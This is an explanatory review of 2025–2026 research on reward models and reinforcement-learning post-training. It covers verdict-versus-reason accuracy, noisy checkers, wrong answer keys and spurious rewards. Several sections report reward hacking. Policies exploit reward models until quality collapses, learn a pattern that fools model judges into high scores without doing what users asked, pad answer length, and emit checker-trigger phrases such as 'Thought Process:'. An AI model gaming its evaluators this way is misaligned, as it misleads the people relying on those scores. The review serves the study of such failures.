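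A reward model that does well in best-of-N can still do badly in PPO. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) used UltraRM-13B as the simulated judge and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. Three of the reward models did about equally well in best-of-N, but under PPO two of them quickly led to reward hacking and the policy got worse.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an accurate reward model with too little variance that arose in ordinary training, whereas Razin and colleagues had to construct one to test their theory. A judge with 8 billion parameters was very accurate on a fixed set of answers, yet gave almost the same score to all four answers in each GRPO group. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters spread its scores more widely and trained the best policy in the comparison, as graded by GPT-4o. The researchers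 examined only eight groups per judge, all from step 800 of training. By then the policy may have learned to get top scores from the larger judge on nearly every answer, so the narrow spread might not have been present at the start.

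## Recent training runs in which equally accurate reward models diverged

Two reward models can score almost identically on several accuracy benchmarks and still have opposite effects on the same policy. *R-Align*, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Both reason about a pair of answers before naming the better one. HelpSteer3 is a set of expert preferences with written reasons, and the Arena votes come from Frick and colleagues' benchmark.

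| Test | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Right verdicts with a wrong reason, Qwen3-14B | Right verdicts with a wrong reason, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (split into pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Arena votes | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B by PPO with each reward model. For every prompt, the reward model compared the policy's answer with a reference answer from another model. The policy earned +1 if its answer won and −1 if it lost or ran much longer than the reference. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on benchmarks, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, so it had learned to win more comparisons without writing better answers. The scale of the scores can't explain the difference, because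 the reward took only two values.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

*R-Align* attributes the collapse to what the right-hand columns of the table measure. In its example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer offers comfort and a short bulleted list of advice, and the other lectures the user about anxiety. The reward model correctly prefers the comforting answer, but its stated reason is that bullet points are easy to scan. This mistake doesn't affect the ranking of this pair. During training, though, a policy can add bullet points without adding sympathy, and a reward model that actually relies on formatting will give those answers higher scores.

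To check the reasons, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference judgment for each pair. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged three human reviewers' comments. The other two datasets record only which answer won, so Gemini inferred the reasons. It then picked out the decisive points in each reference judgment and checked whether the reward model's reasons included them. Vague remarks such as "A is more detailed" did not count. In 53 cases that people also checked, Gemini's decisions closely matched theirs, with an F1 score of 0.90 out of 1.

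A judge choosing between two answers can easily be right by luck. If it understood half the pairs and guessed on the rest, it would be right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts would be guesses. Luck matters much less in mathematics, because a solver rarely guesses the correct number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that language models almost never reached a correct mathematical answer through invalid reasoning, but on HelpSteer3 they often picked the right answer and gave a flawed critique.

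A written reason is only indirect evidence of what produced the verdict, since a language model can pick a winner first and justify the choice afterwards. There may also be several good reasons to prefer an answer, but on the Arena votes, a reward model fails the check if its reason differs from Gemini's guess about what the voters liked.

### What training on reasons changed

*R-Align* then trained reward models from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in two ways. One version earned a reward for every correct verdict, and the other only when the reason it gave also passed a check. The open model GPT-OSS-120B did the checking because Gemini would have cost too much. *R-Align* used each of these reward models, and each of the two original Qwen3 models, to train the same Qwen3-8B policy. The last two columns below are averages calculated from the published scores. The checkable tests cover mathematics,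 science, code and precise instructions.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 accuracy | Verdict and reason both right | Policy, 5 checkable tests | Policy, 3 conversation tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | | | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 55.4 | 66.8 |
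| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 57.0 | 69.5 |

The two trained 8B reward models are the best-controlled pair in the paper. They have the same starting point and training prompts, and their accuracies differ by at most 0.6 points on all three benchmarks, but the one trained on reasons produced a policy that scored 2.1 points higher over the eight tests. The 14B comparison is less controlled, because training on reasons also raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 88.1% to 92.0%. At both sizes, the reference judgments gave the reward model trained on reasons information from Gemini that its counterpart never received, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger teacher.

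No policy in the table beat the untrained one on the checkable tests. Training on reasons reduced the decline on those tests, and all of the net improvement came from conversation.

*R-Align* also reports that the share of pairs with both verdict and reason right had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the policy's average score, against 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. Seven reward models went into those figures: the six in the table and RRM-32B. Leaving out RRM-32B changes the picture a good deal:

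| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Verdict and reason, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Verdict and reason, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Arena votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

So most of accuracy's apparent failure comes from one reward model, RRM-32B. The failure is still real, since a developer choosing by benchmark score could easily have picked that model. But six or seven data points can't establish that checking reasons predicts training results almost perfectly. In one small counterexample from the table, training the 14B model on verdicts made its reasons worse, yet its policy's overall average was slightly higher than that of the original Qwen3-14B, at 59.4 against 59.1.

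### Counting the human reasons a judge finds

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure agreement of reasons on a finer scale. They took human comments from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split each one into separate points, keeping examples with three to seven. The judge under test lists its five main reasons. Another language model scores how well each of them matches each human point, from 0 to 1, and then finds the best one-to-one pairing, so that a single broad remark can't count several times. If $S_k$ is the total score of that pairing on example $k$, and there are $n_k$ human points, then

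$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

In one example, a user asked for short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human reviewer made four points. Answer A left out the name, used hashtags and broke the character limit, and answer B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly chose B, but o3 found three of the four points, for a score of 75%, while o3-mini found none. o3-mini praised B's emoji and credited B for stating that its advertisements were under 100 characters, without checking the length of A's.

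Among 19 language models, o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's at similar accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but had much lower rationale consistency. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the points humans made. The scores hardly changed when a different model did the matching, and the judges ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing examples with other annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85). The paper calls right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but its evidence is about shortcuts, while the term usually refers to a model hiding its goals during training.

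Training on verdicts alone encouraged those shortcuts. It lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 and raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied the verdict reward by a score for the reasons. This score is highest when the reasons that match human points are listed first. The change raised consistency to 0.37. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

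They then trained a 30-billion-parameter policy with each kind of reward model and tested each policy on Arena-Hard v2, where a model judge compares its answers to difficult user requests with a baseline model's.

| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6 | 41.1 |
| Reward model trained on verdicts | 19.1 | 62.0 |
| Reward model trained on verdicts and reasons | 21.2 | 69.1 |

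The published intervals overlap for hard prompts but not for creative writing, so the 7-point gain there is the firmer result. However, the reward model trained on reasons was also more accurate, by 2.2 points on RM-Bench and 6.3 on JudgeBench, a test of difficult reasoning. That could explain some or all of the gain.

This paper and *R-Align* have no authors in common, although both teams include people at Tsinghua University. Their evidence overlaps, though, since both take human reasons from HelpSteer3, train Qwen3 models as judges, withhold reward when a correct verdict comes with bad reasons, and test policies on Arena-Hard v2. *R-Align* checks the reasons with a pass or fail on the decisive points, while this paper uses a graded count of human points. StepFun, the company behind *R-Align*, has since used the idea in a released model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that penalizing flawed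 reasoning in the reward model improved every benchmark by 0.5% to 3% over 200 training steps, but this is not an independent replication.

### The same accuracy with and without pre-training

Equally accurate reward models can also diverge when they write no reasons. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) present POLAR, a reward model that scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. They first trained it to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model, which needs no human labels, and then fine-tuned it on about 150,000 prompts with human rankings.

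The 7-billion-parameter POLAR reward model was 76.3% accurate, and a model of the same size fine-tuned on the same rankings without POLAR's pre-training was 76.5% accurate. When each was used to train InternLM3-8B by PPO, the policy's average over 20 benchmarks rose from 56.5 to 63.2 with POLAR and to 60.8 with the other model. Both reward models were given reference answers, so the references can't explain the gap. A 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR was only 74.0% accurate, but the policy trained with it averaged 62.6, which was also higher than the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model that lacked the pre-training.

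Accuracy was still useful in this experiment. Its correlation with the policy's score was 0.83 across all six variants, including two that worked without references. Dou and colleagues suggest that preference tests miss some distinctions that matter in training, but they don't identify which ones.

One possible explanation is that reward models can give equally correct answers very different scores, which the Ties subset of RewardBench 2 tests for. In one of POLAR's own examples, the question is how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". POLAR-7B gave −1.3 to a correct answer worded slightly differently from the reference, −6.5 to a correct answer that counted the letters first, and −9.5 to a wrong one. Both correct answers rank above the wrong one, but if a policy gave these three answers equally often, the one that counted the letters first would score 0.7 below the average, and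 training would discourage it.

### Does a larger reward model train a better policy?

Dou and colleagues trained four policies with seven reward models, averaging over several random seeds. The scores are averages over 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model | InternLM3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 47.4 | 55.0 | 64.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 57.8 | 48.1 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
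| InternLM2-20B | 58.1 | 47.7 | 56.2 | 65.3 |
| Skywork-8B | 57.9 | 49.2 | 57.0 | 66.1 |
| Skywork-27B | 58.3 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 66.6 |
| WorldPM-72B | 60.5 | 49.6 | 58.8 | 67.2 |
| POLAR-1.8B | 62.6 | 52.7 | 60.4 | 68.6 |
| POLAR-7B | 63.2 | 56.3 | 60.9 | 70.5 |

Within each family, the larger reward model trained the better policy in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was InternLM2 with Llama-3.1-8B, a policy for which human voters had also preferred the 7B version in an earlier comparison. Size matters much less across families, since POLAR-1.8B beat WorldPM-72B on every policy. However, POLAR is Dou and colleagues' own method, and it relies on reference answers that the other reward models were not built to use. Those models performed worse when the researchers gave them the references.

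Some scores on individual tests fell sharply, which the averages don't show. Training Llama-3.1-8B with the InternLM2-7B reward model raised its score on AlpacaEval, a chat test, from 24 to 49, but lowered its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 71 to 54. Qwen2.5-32B scored 89.4 in mathematics before training, 89.3 after training with the smaller Skywork reward model, and 86.8 after training with the larger one.

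NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 series on 82,000 preference pairs. Their RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0 to 95.2. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the largest reward model gave the best Arena-Hard result after an adjustment for length and formatting. The policy trained with the smallest reward model earned higher rewards by writing longer answers, and much of its Arena-Hard score disappeared with the adjustment. Answer lengths stayed far steadier with the largest reward model. Accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition was about 3% higher with the largest than with the smallest, and code results were within 1%.

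In this series the largest reward model was also the most accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and accuracy. It does suggest that reward models 3 points apart near the top of RewardBench can differ greatly in how easily a policy exploits them. The researchers also report that, in their wider experience, reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the top scorer did not always produce the best one. They attribute this to the benchmark being saturated and to reward models having different weaknesses.

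The smallest reward model also required more measures to keep training stable. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent an early collapse. Averaging the loss over whole answers and squashing the rewards extended stable training from 350 steps to 950, and the Arena-Hard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8. After the adjustment for style, squashing the rewards lowered the score slightly, from 46.6 to 45.8. The 72B reward model did as well without any of these measures, although that test used a different and much stronger policy. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often destabilized training, which fits the finding in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that accuracy measured on other prompts predicted results poorly.

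NVIDIA's next model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), uses an even larger generative reward model, with 235 billion parameters, to compare every pair of the policy's answers to a prompt. Training still adjusts rewards for length and gives a bonus for concise answers.

A specialised reward model can train a better policy than a more accurate general one. In *CodeScaler* (2026), Skywork's 8B reward model scored 81.5 on RM-Bench and AceCodeRM-7B scored 72.2, but the policy trained with Skywork's model averaged 29.3 on code benchmarks, against 33.2 for AceCodeRM's. RM-Bench also covers chat, mathematics and safety, so its average is a poor measure of accuracy on code. Policies trained with the paper's own reward models averaged 35.4 with the 1.7B version and 38.6 with the 8B. The 1.7B version chose worse programs than Skywork's model in best-of-8, but the policy it trained scored 6 points higher.

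### Policies that mislead the evaluating judge

Many of these results rely on a language model to evaluate the trained policy, and training can exploit that evaluation too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the simulated judge and fine-tuned Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. After fine-tuning, judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with GPT-OSS-120B only slightly more than judges that scored immediately, but the two kinds of judge had very different effects on policies. Policies trained under the non-reasoning judges, which had up to 14 billion parameters, showed the familiar rise and fall in true reward. A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained under a reasoning judge with only 4 billion parameters reached very high scores from GPT-OSS-120B.

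Raychev and colleagues found the opposite in most of their comparisons, where verdict-only judges trained better policies. The results may conflict because the reasoning judges were trained differently. Those in the earlier experiment first learned to copy the simulated judge's reasoning, a step Liu and colleagues found essential. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning on verdicts, which gives no direct guidance about the reasoning. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also differ in their tasks, judges and policy training methods.

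The high scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policy had learned a pattern that model judges rate highly even though it doesn't do what the user asked. GPT-4.1, the usual grader for Arena-Hard v2, also rated it highly. The 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, enough to rank above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

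Nothing suggests that the policies in *R-Align* or *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* used this trick. But *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports its clearest gain on creative writing in Arena-Hard v2, and it reports no results for its policies on tests with checkable answers. *R-Align*, Dou and colleagues and *Nemotron-Cascade* all include tests of mathematics and code, where a persuasive wrong answer still fails.

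## Training on deliberately wrong rewards in tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, researchers know which answers are right before training starts. They can therefore add a known amount of error to the reward, train a policy, and test it on new questions with known answers, without relying on a judge that the policy might mislead. The reward is also either 1 or 0, so the scores cannot bunch together in a narrow range as a reward model's can.

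The errors can be random or systematic. Suppose the task is to add all the primes below 20, which gives 77. A checker that errs at random might reject 77 on one attempt and accept it on the next, but right answers still earn more on average, and the errors cancel out over many attempts. The error is systematic if the answer key lists 75 because its author forgot that 2 is prime. Every solution ending in 75 then earns 1 and every solution ending in 77 earns 0, so more attempts reinforce the mistake.

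Both kinds occur in ordinary training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the structure of the errors affects training more than their rate does.

### How random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a checker accepts right answers at rate $t$ and wrong answers at rate $f$, and the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$. The average reward is $pt + (1-p)f$. Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of answer gives the expected advantages:

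$$A_{\text{right}} = (1-p)(t-f), \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -p\,(t-f)$$

For a perfect checker, $t - f = 1$. Random errors therefore multiply every expected advantage by $t - f$, which leaves the direction of the average update unchanged as long as $t$ is larger than $f$. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, each expected advantage is 0.6 times what it would be with a perfect checker.

The smaller signal is harder to detect, because individual rewards vary about as much as before. Averaging over $N$ answers shrinks the random part of the gradient by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio takes $1/0.6^2$, or roughly 2.8, times as many samples. That figure applies to questions the policy gets right about half the time. If the policy gets a question right one time in ten, the faulty checker also raises the variance of the rewards from 0.09 to 0.23, and training needs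 roughly 7 times as many samples. A checker with $t = 0.7$ and $f = 0.1$ has the same gap but needs only about 4 times as many on that question. On hard questions, accepting wrong answers increases the number of samples needed more than rejecting correct ones does, because most answers are wrong.

The gap determines the checker's accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. With half a point for ties, that accuracy is $(1 + t - f)/2$, or 80% in the example. So when errors are purely random, accuracy determines the average size and direction of the push on the policy.

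Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for two real checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a gap of about 0.90 between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a gap of about 0.50. These errors are not all random, so the gap alone isn't enough to predict how well either checker would train a policy.

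### Does noise change the speed of learning or the end point?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn the same gap into a theory of GRPO. They group a policy's answers to a question into a few recurring ways of solving it, each right or wrong, and follow the total probability $b$ of the wrong ones. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong way, it changes over training time $s$ as

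$$\frac{db}{ds} = -\,\eta\,\frac{t-f}{\sigma(b)}\;b^2(1-b)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(b)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, by which GRPO divides. One factor of $b(1-b)$ appears because the policy has to produce both kinds of answer to learn from the contrast. The other appears because changing a logit hardly moves a probability that is already close to 0 or 1.

Everything else on the right-hand side is positive, so the sign of the gap $t-f$ decides the outcome. If the gap is positive, wrong answers disappear. If it is zero, the policy drifts without direction, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. The theory predicts that a noisy checker with a positive gap eventually trains as good a policy as a perfect one. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate", and estimate that a gap of 0.5 requires about twice as many steps as a perfect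 checker.

The delay grows towards the end of training. For $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, the equation implies that the policy takes about 1.9 times as long as with a perfect checker to go from 90% wrong to 10% wrong, and about 3.5 times as long to go from 10% to 1%. With a perfect checker, the rewards hardly vary once most answers are right, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so the few remaining mistakes count heavily. Random rejections of right answers keep the standard deviation up, so those mistakes count for less. In the paper's formulas for late training, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to $1/s^2$ if the checker never rejects a right answer, but only $1/s$ if it sometimes does.

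Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while adding errors to the unit test results. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative. But training lasted only two epochs, and by then noise had also lowered the score. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policy scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With a gap of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were right answers marked wrong, and 14.6 when most were wrong answers marked right.

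A KL penalty can make the loss of accuracy from wrong rewards permanent. Under the penalized objective from earlier sections, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{(t-f)/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a policy that starts out right half the time ends up right 99% of the time with a perfect checker, 95% when the gap $t-f$ is 0.6, and 82% when it is 0.3. Longer training would not raise these figures. In Gupta and Joshi's experiments with a KL penalty and a fixed number of epochs, randomly flipping rewards lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model, though part of that drop came from leaving out GRPO's clipping.

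Other experiments gave better or worse results than the theory predicts. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers flipped every reward on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards on 30% of the questions, although the average gap was still 0.4.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares different patterns of noise and agrees with Rad and colleagues that errors mainly affect training speed if the reward still carries some information. Gupta and Joshi report, however, that the pattern also mattered. Flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, even though this leaves a larger average gap between the rewards for correct and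 incorrect answers (0.8 instead of 0.7).

This is probably because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the policy answers a question correctly in all eight attempts, the rewards are equal when they are clean or all flipped together, so the group doesn't change the policy. When each reward is flipped independently with 10% probability, 57% of such groups contain at least one wrong reward. If exactly one is wrong, the correct answer with that reward gets an advantage of −2.65, and the policy takes a full-size step caused only by the flipped reward.

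If developers know $t$ and $f$, they can replace each reward $r$ with $(r-f)/(t-f)$, which averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. In the example, a reward of 1 becomes 1.17 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.5. This corrects the average but adds no information, and it amplifies the noise when $t-f$ is small. It also assumes that all right answers have the same chance of being misgraded, and that all wrong answers do too, which isn't true when the answer key is wrong.

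### Two studies of wrong answer keys

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on up to 2,048 questions in mathematics, science or graph puzzles, after replacing some reference answers with wrong ones. With up to 30% wrong labels, most models did nearly as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels. But at 50%, Llama got worse in mathematics and science, and Qwen got worse on the graph puzzles.

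Zhu and Kang (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrong labels lowered accuracy at every proportion they tested, by 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Training entirely on wrong labels worked no better than rewarding the model for putting anything in the required answer box.

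The two studies made and checked their wrong labels differently:

| | Rahman and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The most common wrong answer among 96 from the model | The model's own majority answer, where that was wrong |
| Check that it was wrong | Automatic checker | List of valid answers from GPT-5 Pro, automatic checker, GPT-5 judge, manual samples |
| Questions | Those the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, spread over that range | Those on which the majority answer was wrong |

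Zhu and Kang took their labels from an earlier experiment. When they inspected 20 of the supposedly wrong ones, 8 turned out to be right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent expression. Their full procedure removed 16.4% of the labels. (If that were the true rate, a sample of 20 would contain 8 or more right labels only about 1% of the time, so some may have slipped through.)

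Rahman and colleagues relied on an automatic checker, so some of the labels they counted as wrong were probably correct. If that share were also 16.4%, their 30% noise level would really be 25%, and their 70% level would be 59%. The noise would be milder, but the conflict would remain.

The choice of questions probably matters more. Zhu and Kang use the answer the model already prefers as the wrong label, so training rewards it often from the start. Their policy received 149% more reward on wrong labels than on clean ones. In the other study, the model usually got many of the questions right, so the most common wrong answer could be rare, and training would reinforce it slowly.

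The disagreement is also smaller than the two conclusions suggest. On MATH-500, Zhu and Kang's policy scored only 9 points lower with all labels wrong than with all labels right. If making 30% of the labels wrong lowered the score by a third of that, the resulting curve would still look close to the one for correct labels. Qwen can lose only a little from wrong labels in mathematics because much of its improvement doesn't depend on right ones. Llama tolerated fewer errors, and later experiments show that it benefits less from uninformative rewards. In mathematics, it earned almost the same training reward whatever share of the labels was wrong, so it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

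Zhu and Kang then tried five variants of GRPO meant to make training more robust, with half the labels wrong. The variants changed the clipping, discarded groups with equal rewards, or corrected biases in the gradient. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training with clean labels. One variant corrects for label noise using known error rates, but it failed even with the true rates because the errors depended on the question.

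They found similar damage from real human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that contained errors. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected versions. This is the stronger evidence that wrong answer keys matter in practice, because nobody chose the errors to match the models' own mistakes.

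### Wrong labels that the policy never produces

A wrong label can mislead the policy only if the policy sometimes gives the labeled answer. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call such labels active. If the policy never gives the labeled answer, the label is inactive, and the policy learns nothing from the question because every attempt earns 0.

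In their experiments, accuracy on correctly and wrongly labelled questions rose together at first. Later, the wrongly labelled ones fell behind. Yang and colleagues attribute the early rise to shared parameters, since learning to solve one problem helps with others. Their theorem says that right answers keep gaining on wrongly labelled questions if

$$\kappa\,(1-\rho)\,G_c \;>\; \rho\,G_n$$

where $\rho$ is the share of wrong labels, $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled questions, and $\kappa$ measures how much a lesson from one question carries over to another. If $G_c$ and $G_n$ are equal, training tolerates up to 50% wrong labels with $\kappa = 1$ and up to 33% with $\kappa = 0.5$. This fits the finding that no single dose is safe for all models and subjects.

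The theorem also requires the right answer to be more likely than the wrong label at the start of training. That was often true of the questions Rahman and colleagues used, but usually false in Zhu and Kang's dataset, where the wrong label was the majority answer.

Yang and colleagues use the early rise to repair labels during training. If the policy's most common answer to a question becomes more frequent over time and stays the same from one epoch to the next, it replaces the label. They tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base with 800 questions, first with inactive labels. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 24.8:

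| Share of inactive wrong labels | Ordinary GRPO | With label repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 |

Inactive labels did more harm than their name suggests. When half the labels were inactive, the policy still had 400 correctly labelled questions. That might have been enough, since Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen's results in mathematics were almost the same with 8 questions as with 2,048. One possible reason for the harm is that half the attempts produced no update, so the policy learned less in the same number of steps.

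Across all doses, repair added an average of 3.6 points with inactive labels and 3.9 with active ones. This is consistent with Zhu and Kang, whose five variants did not change the labels. But repair would struggle with their dataset, because when the wrong label is the model's own majority answer, the method would at first keep it.

Zhu and Kang also tried labels that were random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. These labels should mostly have no effect, yet the policy scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. Chance matches are a likely cause. If one answer in a group of 16 matches the label, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.9, even if its reasoning is poor.

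### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Some checkers make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature, such as a particular word. The policy can then learn to produce that feature. In Gupta and Joshi's arithmetic experiments, a checker accepted any answer containing a chosen trigger. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because it brought too little reward compared with solving the problem.

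A trigger, like the overrated one-in-1,000 answer described earlier, can be too rare to affect measured accuracy and still come to dominate the policy's answers during training. The same trigger earns reward on every question, while each right answer earns it on only one, so the policy can learn the trigger from the whole training set.

Language-model checkers are especially easy to fool. Gupta and Joshi cite a training run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the checker accepted as a correct answer. In another experiment, training collapsed for 5 of 10 random seeds, mostly into empty answers.

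Systematic errors do less harm when the policy can't exploit them. Weak unit tests for a set of programming problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2. Policies can also learn to avoid having correct answers rejected. One policy began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

### Random rewards that improved Qwen

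In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training with a reward that ignores the answer made Qwen2.5-Math-7B much better at mathematics, though by the $t-f$ rule the model should learn nothing from such a reward. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps under five rewards. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

| Reward | When an answer earns 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
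| Ground truth | It matches the right answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | It matches a label chosen because it was wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Half the time, whatever it contains | +21.4 |
| Format | It contains a filled answer box | +13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models (OLMo is a fully open family from the Allen Institute for AI) usually gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, ground truth rewards clearly did best, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

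The result with incorrect labels is the easiest to explain. Zhu and Kang later inspected these labels and found that at least 16.4% were correct. Shao and colleagues had already suggested that many of the wrong labels were close to the truth, and that a policy had to produce a readable final answer to match any label. After Zhu and Kang removed the correct labels, training on the rest scored 9 points below training on ground truth on MATH-500, compared with 5 points below in the original experiment, and the gain was no better than with format rewards.

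The gain from random rewards is harder to explain, because these rewards contain no information about the answers. Shao and colleagues point to an ability the model already had. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and predicted the output, although it had no way to run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had not changed, that shift would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, roughly half the observed gain.

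Two interventions support this account. Forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, while the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. When Shao and colleagues combined the format reward with a ban on Python, the reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect reward still improved its MATH-500 score under the ban, so other changes in behavior, such as less repetition, must matter too.

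Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards favour code because of GRPO's clipping. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping stops it, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping lets common tokens gain more, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to write. When they disabled clipping in three different ways, the steady gains disappeared, and results varied by chance from run to run. In a 2026 revision, they make this mechanism the paper's main focus and add that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

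Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. They derive a limit on the bias from clipping and argue that it is too small for a model to learn from. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy more confident and less varied, which helps or hurts depending on the model. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models. They propose instead that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because fewer of the randomly rewarded answers are wrong.

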